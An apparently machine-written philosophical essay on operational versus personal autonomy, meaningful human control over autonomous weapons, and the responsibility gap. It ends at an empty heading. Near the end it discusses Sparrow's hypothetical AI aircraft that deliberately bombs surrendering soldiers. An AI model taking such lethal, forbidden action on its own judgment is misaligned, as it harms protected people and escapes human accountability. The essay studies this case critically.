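# Operational and personal autonomy: how much control humans must keep over autonomous weapons and surgical robots

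## What "autonomous" means for a machine and for a person

Autonomy means self-government. Engineers use the word for machines that do a job without a person's help, while philosophers and lawyers use it for people who run their lives by their own reasons and values. A thermostat is autonomous in the engineers' sense, because it turns a boiler on and off by itself, but not in the philosophers' sense. Both senses appear in debates about weapons that pick out and attack targets and robots that operate on patients. In these debates, soldiers, surgeons and lawmakers have to settle how much control a human should keep over a machine that can do part of the work alone.

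Using the same word for machines and people makes those debates harder. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, point out that people developed the terms "autonomy" and "responsibility" to apply to one another. "Autonomous" describes a robot that interacts with its surroundings without remote control, but the word is normative when applied to a person because it implies claims about how others ought to treat them. Anyone who confuses the first use with the second attributes human qualities to the machine and treats a description as if it settled what ought to be. For example, "The autonomous weapon chose the wrong target" may describe the mechanism accurately, but it also suggests that the weapon could answer for the choice.

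### Operational autonomy

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, call the machine's kind of independence operational autonomy. By their definition, a robot has it if, once someone has activated it, it can carry out a given task without further human intervention. A machine is therefore operationally autonomous only with respect to particular tasks.

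A drone that flies itself to a patrol area but launches missiles only on its crew's orders is autonomous at navigation but not at attack. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, reproduces a 2012 parliamentary answer about the Reaper, an armed drone that British forces were then flying in Afghanistan. The government said that the Reaper was not an autonomous system and that its crew commanded every use of its weapons. On a task-relative definition, the crew's control of the weapons shows only that the Reaper was not autonomous at attacking, not how much of the flying it did by itself.

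A weapon can be autonomous in selecting a target but not in selecting the area it searches. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes sensor-fused weapons such as the SMArt 155, for which a commander positions a search area shortly before launch. Once the weapon is released, its sensors scan that area for anything that fits a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon homes in on the first match and detonates. The commander has no further say over what it hits inside the area.

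Specialists call selecting and attacking targets the critical functions of a weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain that these functions are critical because the law of armed conflict regulates them closely, the responsibility of individuals and states depends on them, and performing them involves moral choices about other people's lives, bodies and homes. A drone that only navigates by itself raises these issues much less, which is why diplomats have focused on targeting.

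Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a definition that covers both thermostats and robots that stitch tissue, though it may look too broad to be useful. According to Article 36, engineers reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that work without supervision in open, changing surroundings, which would exclude thermostats. In an earlier paper in Italian, *I sistemi robotici ad autonomia crescente tra etica e diritto* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that they have no precise criterion for separating sophisticated autonomous systems from simple ones. They do not think they need one, because the new ethical and legal problems come from particular tasks that require perception, cognition and judgment and that only people could perform until recently. Their approach seems better because it bases the concern on what a machine does, which people can examine, rather than on a general property that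 some machines have and others lack.

Operational autonomy comes in degrees. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, measures it by the range of inputs to which a machine responds and the range of conditions in which it can work without real-time human input. Funk and Coeckelbergh measure it by the share of an action that has passed from the human body to the tool. A person using a hand axe supplies the energy, movement and control, while a weaving machine takes over the energy and some of the routine. Their most advanced existing category, in which they place some social robots, covers machines that set a few of their own goals while a person monitors them and steps in when something fails. The category beyond that is a wholly autonomous tool, which they regard as science fiction.

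### Personal autonomy

The other sense is much older. The word's root meaning is self-rule, and the ancient Greeks applied it mainly to self-governing cities and states. Formosa credits the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant with linking autonomy to the reason of individual people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out Kant's argument roughly as follows. Someone who uses reasons to choose what to do has to think of herself as free, with nothing outside her own will standing in her way. Freedom also requires a law to guide her decisions, and she must give herself that law, because one imposed from outside would take away her freedom. The law cannot rest on her particular desires or circumstances, which are contingent, so it must be fit for everyone. Kant called this law the categorical imperative, which requires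 people to act only on principles that they could consistently will as universal law. The capacity to impose this law on oneself depends on nothing peculiar to one person, so everyone who has it owes respect to everyone else who has it.

Philosophers now call this moral autonomy, and use "personal autonomy" for a trait that people can show in any part of their lives, whether or not it involves morality. A person can be autonomous overall but lack autonomy in one area. For example, an addicted smoker may be unable to control her smoking but govern the rest of her life well.

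Most theories of personal autonomy include two kinds of conditions. Competence conditions require that a person be able to think rationally, control herself, reflect critically on her values and imagine being different. Some philosophers add attitudes such as self-respect and self-trust, because they think nobody can run her own life while believing her judgment is worthless. Authenticity conditions concern where her values come from. The values must be her own, and manipulation, coercion or oppression can prevent that even if she reasons perfectly well.

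The theories disagree about what makes a value one's own. Procedural theories consider only how a person arrived at a choice, not what the choice is. The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished desires for things from desires about desires. An addict's desire for the drug is a first-order desire. If she also wishes that this craving did not move her to act, her second-order desire conflicts with it, and she does not act autonomously when she takes the drug. On a strict reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes, an addict with no objection to her craving governs herself even though she could not resist it if she tried.

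This account faces two objections. The first is that it leads to a regress. If a first-order desire needs endorsement from a higher-order desire before it counts as mine, it is unclear why the higher-order desire should count as mine without its own endorsement, and so on. John Christman tries to stop the regress by appealing to a value's history. On his view, a value is a person's own if she would not revise it on learning how she came to hold it. The second objection concerns upbringing. Formosa retells the much-discussed case of a 1950s housewife who sincerely endorses the view that a wife should be subservient to her husband, because her upbringing has left her unable to see what is wrong with it. Her desires are consistent at every level, yet many people hesitate to say that she rules herself.

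Substantive theories also consider what the housewife values. On some Kantian versions, a person is autonomous only when she acts from a recognition of the dignity of all rational agents, including herself, which a subservient person does not do. These theories require somebody to say which values are the right ones, and a critic can object that "autonomous" then becomes a compliment for ways of life the theorist approves of. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes a variant that requires the capacity to modify one's values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones.

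Philosophers also disagree about what kind of reasoning self-government requires. Some hold that a self-governing person must respond to the reasons there actually are. Others hold that she need only be able to examine her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and change them accordingly. On either view, something is wrong with a person whose education has removed her ability to question her own attitudes. Incompatibilists go further and deny that anyone governs herself if causes beyond her control fully explain what she does.

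These arguments remain unsettled, but surgeons and arms negotiators need not wait for them to be resolved. All the theories start from a being that has motives, and one can ask whether those motives are really its own. Amoroso and Tamburrini's working definition limits personal autonomy to self-aware entities that are conscious of the world around them and can act on their own genuine intentions. They leave to speculation whether anyone will ever build such a machine.

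### The two senses compared

| | Operational autonomy | Personal autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| What has it | A machine, in relation to a task | A person, over a whole life or some part of it |
| Does it come in degrees? | Yes, with the range of tasks and conditions the machine can handle alone | In part: most adults have a basic form, while the ideal form is rare or unattained |
| Does it call for respect? | No | Yes: others should seek consent and refrain from manipulation |
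| Does it ground blame? | No | It helps to, though it may not be enough |

Formosa sees more similarity between human and machine autonomy than the table suggests. He writes that for both people and machines, autonomy means self-government across significant choices, and that whoever hands such choices over loses some of it. But he argues that a robot can also help people achieve ends they value, so he rejects as too simple other AI ethics writers' conclusion that each decision passed to a machine reduces human autonomy. He still holds that the duty to respect autonomy applies only to humans, because they are moral agents and machines, at least for now, are not. A moral agent is a being that can understand moral reasons, act on them and answer for what it does.

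Being answerable for one's actions seems to require moral understanding as well as self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person might govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, and she could then do wrong without being to blame. Operational autonomy supplies neither self-government nor moral understanding. A weapon's ability to find and strike a target unaided is no evidence that it understands why it should not strike a school bus.

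The distinction between operational and personal autonomy means that a machine isn't answerable for an act just because it acted without help. The distinction doesn't determine how much help or supervision people should provide. The weapons debate produced a separate concept to address that question.

### Meaningful human control

People were already calling for human control over weapons when the organisation Article 36 published *Killer Robots* in April 2013. But Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with making the idea central to the discussion by arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks.

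The paper was a reply to the British government. In March 2013, a minister had told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. But a Ministry of Defence doctrine note from two years earlier described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought such a drone would be legal if it properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 objected that the minister's promise was too vague to rule out such a weapon. A human always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous machine, so every weapon is under "human control" in the loosest sense.

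Article 36 listed three minimum requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects there. A human has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each needed timely consideration.

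In November 2013 the organisation Article 36 sent a memorandum to diplomats meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The memorandum describes a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. She meets the requirement of action but completely fails the requirement of information. A court could punish her, but it is hard to see what she should have done differently. Article 36 (2016) later described the fault in terms of her state of mind, saying that she acts "without cognitive clarity or awareness".

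Her job does not make the woman at the button any less autonomous as a person. She may have excellent judgment and entirely her own values, but the job gives her no chance to use them. Putting a person into the process is therefore not enough, because she also needs the information, time, competence and power to make a real judgment.

Article 36 and the ministry disagreed in principle on the harder question of why a person should judge an attack at all. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The ministry thought this proportionality test would be difficult to automate and would probably require some form of artificial intelligence, which it expected within fifteen years. Article 36 replied that no formula determines when the harm becomes excessive. It argued that the law leaves this to the moral judgment of individuals,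 whose compliance has value because they could have chosen otherwise. This is an argument from personal autonomy, and better software would not answer it. Its weakness is that it is unlikely to persuade someone who cares mainly about how many civilians survive and would accept a machine with a better record than the soldiers.

The phrase soon became less precise. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, observed that people were increasingly using it without the words "over individual attacks". Speakers might mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack, and a state could agree to one of these while refusing another.

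### The loop, and what lies outside it

Military writers often describe control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, selects an action and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applies the idea to weapons. With a human in the loop, the robot can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can select targets and use force by itself while an operator supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it can do so without any human input. Researchers have since proposed more detailed scales, with five levels for weapons and six for surgical robots.

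These labels describe who has to act, but not whether that person understands what is happening. The woman at the fire button counts as in the loop whether or not she does. Human Rights Watch identified a similar problem with weapons that have a human on the loop. If supervision is very limited, it considers such a weapon to be in effect out of the loop and counts it as fully autonomous. For example, an operator with only half a second to press a stop button has no effective veto.

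Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore look at the circumstances as well as the position. They consider the *what*, the *where* and the *how* of a machine's action, meaning its task, its environment and its means. A weapon's task includes whether it defends or attacks and whether it aims at people or objects. Its environment covers the area and length of time in which it operates and how predictable the surroundings are. Its means are its powers of perception and cognition. For a surgical robot, these categories include the step of the operation, the part of the body and capabilities such as learning.

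The sensor-fused weapon shows how the three interact. Its means are crude, since, as Article 36 points out, a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could give off the same heat as an armoured vehicle. A tight environment can partly compensate. If the search area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander can be expected to know what else is there, weigh the risk to civilians and call off the attack. If the area grows to a whole district and the time to a day, she no longer knows what else is there, even though the device and its sensors are the same. Article 36 feared that states would use better sensors as a reason to relax these limits. Article 36 (2014) described the existing expectation as human control over when, where and how weapons are used, and over their effects.

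### Deontological and consequentialist reasons

Two ethical traditions inform arguments about how tight the limits should be. In deontological ethics, moral duties guide action, and good results do not always excuse breaching them. One deontological argument for human control is that a moral agent should make decisions about a person's life or body, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

Consequentialists judge choices by their consequences alone. They have a reason to favour a machine if it stitches more reliably than a surgeon or kills fewer bystanders than a soldier, and a reason to oppose it if its spread would make wars easier to start.

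The consequentialist and deontological traditions use different senses of autonomy. A consequentialist comparing a robot's results with a surgeon's needs to know only how well the robot performs the task by itself. The deontological claim rests on a difference between persons and machines that remains however well the machine performs. The two traditions can reach conflicting conclusions. In their 2019 paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini warn against settling such conflicts by mechanically applying one theory or the other. They recommend interpreting the relevant moral rules in concrete situations, and think the result may well be a compromise.

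## Testing a targeting system against the conditions for personal autonomy

Suppose an army sends a drone to patrol twenty kilometres of road behind enemy lines. Engineers have trained its software on thousands of labelled images to sort whatever its cameras and heat sensors detect into tanks, lorries, buses and cars. When an object scores high enough as a tank, the drone dives on it and explodes, without anyone approving the attack. The drone is operationally autonomous at finding, classifying and attacking vehicles, and it might do all of this better than a human crew.

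Philosophers have proposed several conditions for personal autonomy that such a drone seems to fail. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, applies some of them to military systems and concludes that only persons can properly meet the conditions. She holds that this supports the view that giving machines authority over life and death is wrong however advanced they become. She argues for parts of this case but only asserts others, and an assertion may be safe to make about this drone but not about later systems.

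### Awareness and intentions

Amoroso and Tamburrini's definition of personal autonomy requires both awareness and genuine intentions. The drone keeps a record of its position, battery and damage, and a map of the objects around it. An engineer might call these a model of the drone and its surroundings, but having such a model doesn't seem to be enough for awareness. A car's dashboard also displays the state of the car, and few people think that anything in the car is aware of it.

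There is no agreed test for consciousness, so the judgment that the drone lacks it rests on what most people find obvious rather than on proof. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in 2019 that no device realistically foreseeable from current science and engineering would meet all the conditions, which they then took to include freedom. Their 2021 paper omits freedom from the definition and leaves open whether future devices could meet the conditions, which is easier to defend. The drone lacks personal autonomy if it fails any one condition, so the case against it need not depend on consciousness.

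The drone's intentions are easier to examine. In one sense it clearly has the goal of destroying tanks. Hakli and Mäkelä note in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that most roboticists and many philosophers would probably grant robots simple beliefs, desires and intentions. Some of these philosophers follow Daniel Dennett, who recommends describing a system in these terms when doing so helps predict its behavior. Roboticists also use these terms. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, a review of research on how people and robots work together, lists "intentional autonomy" among six forms of robot autonomy, alongside operational and cognitive autonomy.

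The drone's goal is not its own. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, describe a series of steps towards a machine with goals of its own. At the lowest step, a machine learns how to do an assigned task. Higher up, it chooses which tasks to work on from a list, and higher still, it discovers possible goals and selects among them. Full autonomy would mean choosing its own final goals, the ones that all its other goals serve. When they wrote, programmers still set these, although some were as general as "be curious". The drone is at the lowest step because its engineers fixed the goal and left the software to learn how to recognise a tank.

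However, a soldier also gets his targets, and often his values, from other people. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a man who absorbs his tyrannical father's outlook and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of bloodshed, he questions the army's aims and his own, gives up nearly everything he had valued, and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether the same could happen to a robot. It could not happen to the drone. Its engineers know which outputs the software can produce, and a change of purpose is not one of them. This is a stronger reason than any available for the claim about consciousness.

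That reason applies to this drone, though, not to every machine. Pianca and Santucci report three points by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig against the common assumption that an intelligent machine would never change its final goals. People sometimes reorient their whole lives, so a rational machine might too. The ability to review one's goals is a sign of intelligence. And a machine that came to understand the world better might come to understand its goals differently. Pianca and Santucci think such a machine is a distant prospect, mainly because existing ones work in narrow domains and cannot form a general picture of the world.

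### Guidance control

Battaglia takes her central test from the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who set out a theory of moral responsibility in 1998. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) distinguishes the theory's two kinds of control. A person with regulative control could have chosen and acted otherwise. A person with guidance control steers her own behaviour, even if she had no alternative. For example, a learner driver turns left in a dual-control car, and her instructor would have forced the car left if she had tried anything else. She guided the car round the corner even though she could not have made it go elsewhere. Fischer thinks that responsibility requires only guidance control.

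Fischer holds that people can be responsible even if earlier causes fully determine what they do. On his theory, then, it is not enough to argue, as people often do, that a machine cannot be responsible because it only follows its program. The drone has to fail for some other reason.

Guidance control requires that the process that produces an action, which Fischer calls the mechanism, respond to reasons and be the agent's own. To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, one asks what it would do if the agent had a reason to act differently. Fischer requires a stronger ability to recognise reasons than to act on them, so he can hold a weak-willed person responsible for doing what she knew was wrong. Battaglia adds that the reasons must include moral ones.

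The drone responds to some changes. If the tank leaves the patrol area, the drone breaks off. But if the crew climb out and wave a white cloth, it attacks anyway, unless its engineers anticipated that signal. Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 paper lists some of what a soldier has to recognise to tell whether an enemy is out of the fight, including signs of surrender, attempts to deceive, and injuries that leave someone unable to go on. Engineers could try to build a detector for each. But a soldier who understands surrender also recognises it in a man who drops his rifle and kneels, even if nobody told him that kneeling counts as surrender.

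Image-recognition software can also be sensitive to the wrong things. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe an experiment in which Szegedy and colleagues changed a few pixels in a picture of a school bus, and a neural network relabelled the bus as an ostrich, though people could see no difference between the two pictures. The network had evidently relied on some feature that usually goes with being a bus, rather than anything a person would give as a reason for calling it one. The experiment dates from 2014 and shows the limits of one generation of software, and soldiers misidentify vehicles too. Still, it illustrates how a system can get most cases right without recognising the reasons that make the answers right.

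In her chapter, Battaglia explains what responsiveness to reasons involves and contrasts it with a machine's ability to function independently, but she does not take a system, vary its circumstances and show where it fails. Doing this for the drone is easy, but doing it for all possible machines is much harder, because responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees and engineers keep widening the range of things their systems respond to.

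The drone fails the ownership part more completely. According to Fischer, a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She does this by coming to believe, as she grows up, that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. The drone has no beliefs about blame, and nothing in its training resembles a moral education.

But the ownership condition may be too demanding even for people. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, discuss Phil, a character the philosopher Alfred Mele invented to challenge their account. Phil is convinced that causes determine everything and that nobody is ever morally responsible. He considers responsibility a useful myth, but he still cares about other people's suffering and acts accordingly. If a person must believe that she is a fair target for blame before she can be responsible, Phil's philosophy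 seems to excuse whatever he does, which is hard to accept. Unlike the drone, Phil understands blame and has reasons for rejecting it. But his case suggests that believing oneself to be a fair target for blame is not what separates people from machines.

### Answering to other people

Battaglia combines guidance control with theories about how people deal with one another. The British philosopher Peter Strawson argued that holding people responsible involves attitudes such as resentment and gratitude towards them. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall developed this into what he calls the second-person standpoint. On Battaglia's reading, Darwall thinks nobody can fully understand moral obligation from a detached point of view, because being under an obligation partly means that other people have the standing to demand that one fulfil it. If a soldier destroys a bus, the passengers' families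 can demand an explanation from him. They address him as someone who can see that they are entitled to one and respond with a justification or remorse.

She finds a similar idea in Robert Brandom, an American philosopher of language. For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment that others may challenge, and a speaker who defends it with good reasons earns an entitlement to it. To take part in this practice, speakers must not only produce the right sentences but also recognise one another as people who give and ask for reasons. Battaglia concludes that AI systems are outside the practice because they turn inputs into outputs without committing themselves to anything.

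This is clearly true of the drone. After it hits a bus, engineers can extract a log showing the score the software gave the bus and the threshold for attacking. The log explains why the drone attacked, but it does not justify the attack, and nothing the families say in reply will make any difference to the drone.

If the army connected the log to a large language model, a program trained on huge collections of writing to produce text, the families could type in questions. The program might defend the attack fluently, then withdraw that defence when a relative pointed out a mistake. Battaglia writes that AI systems do not respond to challenges or revise their positions through mutual understanding or moral reflection, so she needs to explain why this exchange does not count as doing so. Her general answer is that machine ethics can only produce simulated morality.

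There is good reason to agree with her in this example, because the conversation has no connection to the targeting software. The apology would not stop the drone from attacking the next bus. But engineers could connect the two, so that admitting an error in conversation changed what the drone did afterwards. A critic would then have to identify something else the system lacked, perhaps concern for the dead. Battaglia may be right that machines would always lack it, but she does not argue for this. She moves from what current AI systems lack to forms of accountability that "no machine can replicate", and a description of current systems cannot support a claim about all future ones.

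She also appeals to the discomfort people feel around machines that are almost but not quite human, such as the robot Maria. In her view, this discomfort is a reaction to a disturbance in the way people recognise one another. But it cannot add much to the case against autonomous weapons, because people object just as strongly to the drone, which looks like a small aeroplane rather than a person.

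### Uniform and revisable rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish two kinds of autonomy in following moral or legal rules, a contrast that is easier to test than consciousness or recognition. An agent has performative autonomy if it can learn a rule from past cases and apply it uniformly to new ones. It has reflective autonomy if it can also change the rule by its own overall judgment as society's beliefs and moral views develop. They think machines can have performative autonomy but do not have reflective autonomy, and plausibly will not for a long time.

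Their own example is software that decides court cases. It would treat similar cases alike, which would make the law more predictable. But it would keep applying the rules it had extracted from old judgments after the public had stopped believing in them, and the case law would stagnate.

The same thing could happen on the road that the drone patrols. Suppose the two sides agree a local truce, and villagers start using abandoned armoured vehicles to take the wounded to hospital. The drone still classifies the vehicles as tanks and attacks them. A soldier watching the road would wonder whether the rule still made sense. The army could retrain the software every week, but then people would be revising the rule, and the drone would apply the new version as uniformly as the old one.

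The ability to revise a rule does not always lead to better behaviour. Armies rightly limit soldiers' freedom to reinterpret the rules about when they may fire, because a soldier could use that freedom to decide that surrendering enemies deserve no mercy. Reflective autonomy matters here mainly because it affects what someone can answer for. If a soldier followed a rule he could have questioned, it makes sense to ask him why.

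### Arguments for a smaller gap

Some philosophers think the gap between people and machines is smaller than Battaglia suggests, partly because of the overlap Formosa sees between the two kinds of autonomy. Formosa uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit whose only choices are to eat, sleep or scratch his left ear, now or a little later. The man's mind works perfectly well, but he lacks autonomy because he has nothing worthwhile to choose between. Human autonomy therefore depends partly on the range of options, just as a machine's does.

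But Formosa also points out that worries about manipulation and surveillance apply only to human autonomy. An enemy who tricks a drone into attacking plywood tanks has deceived the army and wasted its drone, but has not wronged the drone. Someone who brainwashes a soldier into attacking the same tanks wrongs the soldier. The overlap that Formosa describes is real, but it concerns how much an agent does for itself, and it does not make the drone capable of having duties or claims.

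Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders went further in 2004 and argued that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. They define an agent as a system that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A version of the drone that kept learning in the field would probably qualify. Floridi and Sanders distinguish being the accountable source of a harm from being responsible for it, so they do not infer that anyone should blame the drone. They argue that the appropriate response to a harmful artificial agent is to modify it, disconnect it or delete it.

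Much of Floridi and Sanders's disagreement with Battaglia is about what to call a moral agent. They can all agree that the drone causes serious harm and that reproaching it would be pointless. The definition still matters when someone uses the term in an argument about what machines should be allowed to do.

Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher, argued in 2025 that agents built on large language models have what he calls functional free will. One of his examples is an imaginary assassination drone. He reasons that nobody can understand what such an agent does without assuming that it has goals, faces real alternatives and controls its behaviour through its intentions. He does not claim that it is conscious.

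If Martela is right, it is harder to deny that machines have intentions, since such a drone might work out for itself that it should watch a bridge because tanks have to cross it. But the army would still have given it the goal that made the bridge worth watching. His argument also has little bearing on the conditions of ownership and answerability, because a system may not understand why anyone would resent what it did, even if we can't predict its behavior without attributing goals to it.

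### A robot with every human capacity

Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually argue that responsibility requires some capacity that robots lack. Hakli and Mäkelä think this strategy is weak because roboticists can promise to build the missing capacity into the next model. They therefore grant for the sake of argument that engineers will one day build robots with consciousness, emotions, self-reflection and an understanding of moral reasons, but argue that such a robot might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired those capacities.

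They rely on another of Mele's thought experiments. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and chooses to work twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has decided after long reflection that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and endorses her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, even though their minds are alike in every relevant respect.

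Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in a similar position to Beth. Its designers have to give it some basic motivation, such as a reward function, which is a formula that scores outcomes. The robot acts to maximise that score. Without any basic motivation, the robot would do nothing, not even learn. It cannot get rid of this motivation, and everything it learns later depends on it. Unlike Beth, the robot had no earlier values for its designers to override, but Mele extends his account to beings whose maker gives them fixed attitudes when creating them.

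An obvious objection is that genes and upbringing shape people in much the same way. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that outside causes can form someone's character without undermining autonomy, depending on the kind of influence. They add that the influence need not come from a person. That makes evolution seem like a source of compulsion too, because it has given people some desires they cannot shed. The best reply available to them is that people can shed enough of their values, as the mercenary did when he became a peace activist. But the ability to shed one's values is a capacity, and roboticists could promise to build that as well.

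Hakli and Mäkelä's conclusion is suitably modest. When they ask whether a robot with all the human capacities would be responsible, they answer "Not necessarily". They offer their argument as a possible explanation of why most people think robots are not moral agents, and they say they have not settled the matter.

### From the distinction to a prohibition

The drone fails several of the conditions by a wide margin. Opponents of autonomous weapons want to conclude that nobody should let it choose whom to kill. Their main argument has the following form:

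1. Only a moral agent may make certain decisions, including the decision to kill someone in an attack.
2. A machine that is only operationally autonomous is not a moral agent.
3. Therefore, such a machine must not make those decisions.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if "moral agent" means the same thing throughout. If the term means a being that can answer for what it does, the drone is not one. Someone who prefers Floridi and Sanders's definition can reply that a drone that learns is a moral agent, but it is then unclear why being a moral agent should qualify anything to decide who dies.

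The differences between operational and personal autonomy support the claim that the machine is not a moral agent, but not the claim that only a moral agent may make the decision. A pacemaker, for example, monitors a patient's heartbeat and sends an electrical pulse when the heart beats too slowly. It has no intentions, cannot respond to moral reasons and cannot be held accountable, and the patient may die if it malfunctions. Yet nobody objects to it on these grounds or demands that a doctor approve each pulse.

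Opponents of the drone therefore need to explain how it differs from the pacemaker, and the difference cannot be that one of them has personal autonomy. They differ in what people use them to do to others. The patient agreed to have the pacemaker, which works for her benefit, whereas the army uses the drone to kill the people in the tank without their consent and for its own purposes. This suggests that the premise about moral agents should cover decisions to harm people without their consent, and not every decision on which a life depends.

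A defender of the drone could also reply that if it has no intentions of its own, perhaps it makes no decisions in any sense that matters morally. The commander decided to destroy any tank on that road, and the drone carried out her decision, as a shell carries out a gunner's. On this view, someone can accept both premises and still use the drone. An opponent then has to show that the commander's decision was too general to count as a decision to kill these people, since she may not have known that the vehicle was there, who was in it or what they were doing. Both sides can agree that the drone lacks personal autonomy, and their dispute is about how much the commander knew.

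### The argument from human dignity

The best-known defence of the claim that only a moral agent may decide to kill appeals to human dignity. As Amoroso and Tamburrini present it, dignity requires that humans themselves make the decisions that affect other people's lives, bodies and property. Someone attacked by a soldier can appeal to their shared humanity, perhaps by raising her hands or calling out. Those who deploy an autonomous weapon remove that possibility in advance for everyone it will ever attack. Battaglia adds that the people it attacks become objects of calculation instead of subjects of moral concern.

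Critics reply that soldiers using ordinary weapons often show their victims no more respect. A family whose house is in the path of a cruise missile cannot appeal to anyone either, and a frightened conscript who shoots at anything that moves gives no thought to the humanity of the people he hits. If dignity requires the killer to consider the victim as a person, much of the killing in war already violates it.

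Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the conscript ignored an appeal he was capable of hearing, and that soldiers in his position do sometimes hold their fire. On this reading, the possibility of mercy is what matters, and the drone has no capacity for it. The missile is a harder case, since nobody can show mercy once it is close to the house. A defender can say that someone chose that house and could have spared it. But someone also chose to send the drone, so the difference must lie in how specific the choice was. An artillery commander who shells a wood because enemy troops may be hiding there does not choose individual victims either. The dignity argument then either condemns many weapons that armies regard as normal or becomes a claim about how much a person should know about the people she is about to kill.

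Accepting the argument could also lead to more deaths. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Suppose that in some battle conscripts would kill ten civilians and drones would kill two. Anyone who rejects the drones on grounds of dignity accepts eight more deaths so that a human could show mercy, whether or not anyone does. Someone who thinks that killing by machine is wrong in itself can accept this, but it is not obvious that doing so shows more respect for the eight additional people killed.

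The dignity argument seems strongest where someone could actually show mercy. If a tank crew climb out with their hands up when a missile is two seconds away, nobody can save them. But the drone may circle above the road for hours before it attacks, and a person watching through its cameras could see the crew surrender during that time and call off the attack. If the army has decided that nobody needs to watch, the crew will die only because of that decision.

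## Who answers when a robot bombs surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines a pilotless aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft understands the situation and attacks deliberately, not because it has malfunctioned or misread its orders. Its reason might be that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that it wants to frighten other enemy troops or avenge robots the enemy destroyed earlier. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom a court should try when there is no pilot.

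Sparrow thinks the answer decides whether an army may use such weapons at all, because an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the people it kills. In his view, treating enemies as more than vermin requires at least that somebody take responsibility for the decision to kill them, and their relatives are entitled to know who made it and why. He also gives a consequentialist reason. If courts could not identify the people responsible for war crimes, they could not prosecute them, and armies would fight more brutally. Sparrow accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he objects to weapons that would typically do so.

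### The programmer, the commander and the machine

The programmers would deserve blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, whoever used it anyway took on that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

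Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. The officer who orders gunners to fire answers for the people they hit, even when shells land off target. Sparrow thinks the comparison would work if autonomy only meant that people couldn't fully predict the machine's behaviour. But these weapons are supposed to choose their own targets, and armies want them partly because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably than ordinary weapons do. If the machine really chooses, the commander's orders influence what it does but don't determine it, so a court that convicted her would punish her for a decision she did not control.

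The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but Sparrow argues that nobody can hold it responsible unless it makes sense to punish it. An army could dock its wages, lock it up, send electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it, but these would not be punishments unless the machine suffered. People would also have to take its suffering seriously enough to feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts any machine will meet this condition. If one did, its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war would no longer spare the army any losses.

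He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people killed, if nobody answers for the bombing, or to the commander, if she answers for it.

### Which sense of "autonomous" the argument needs

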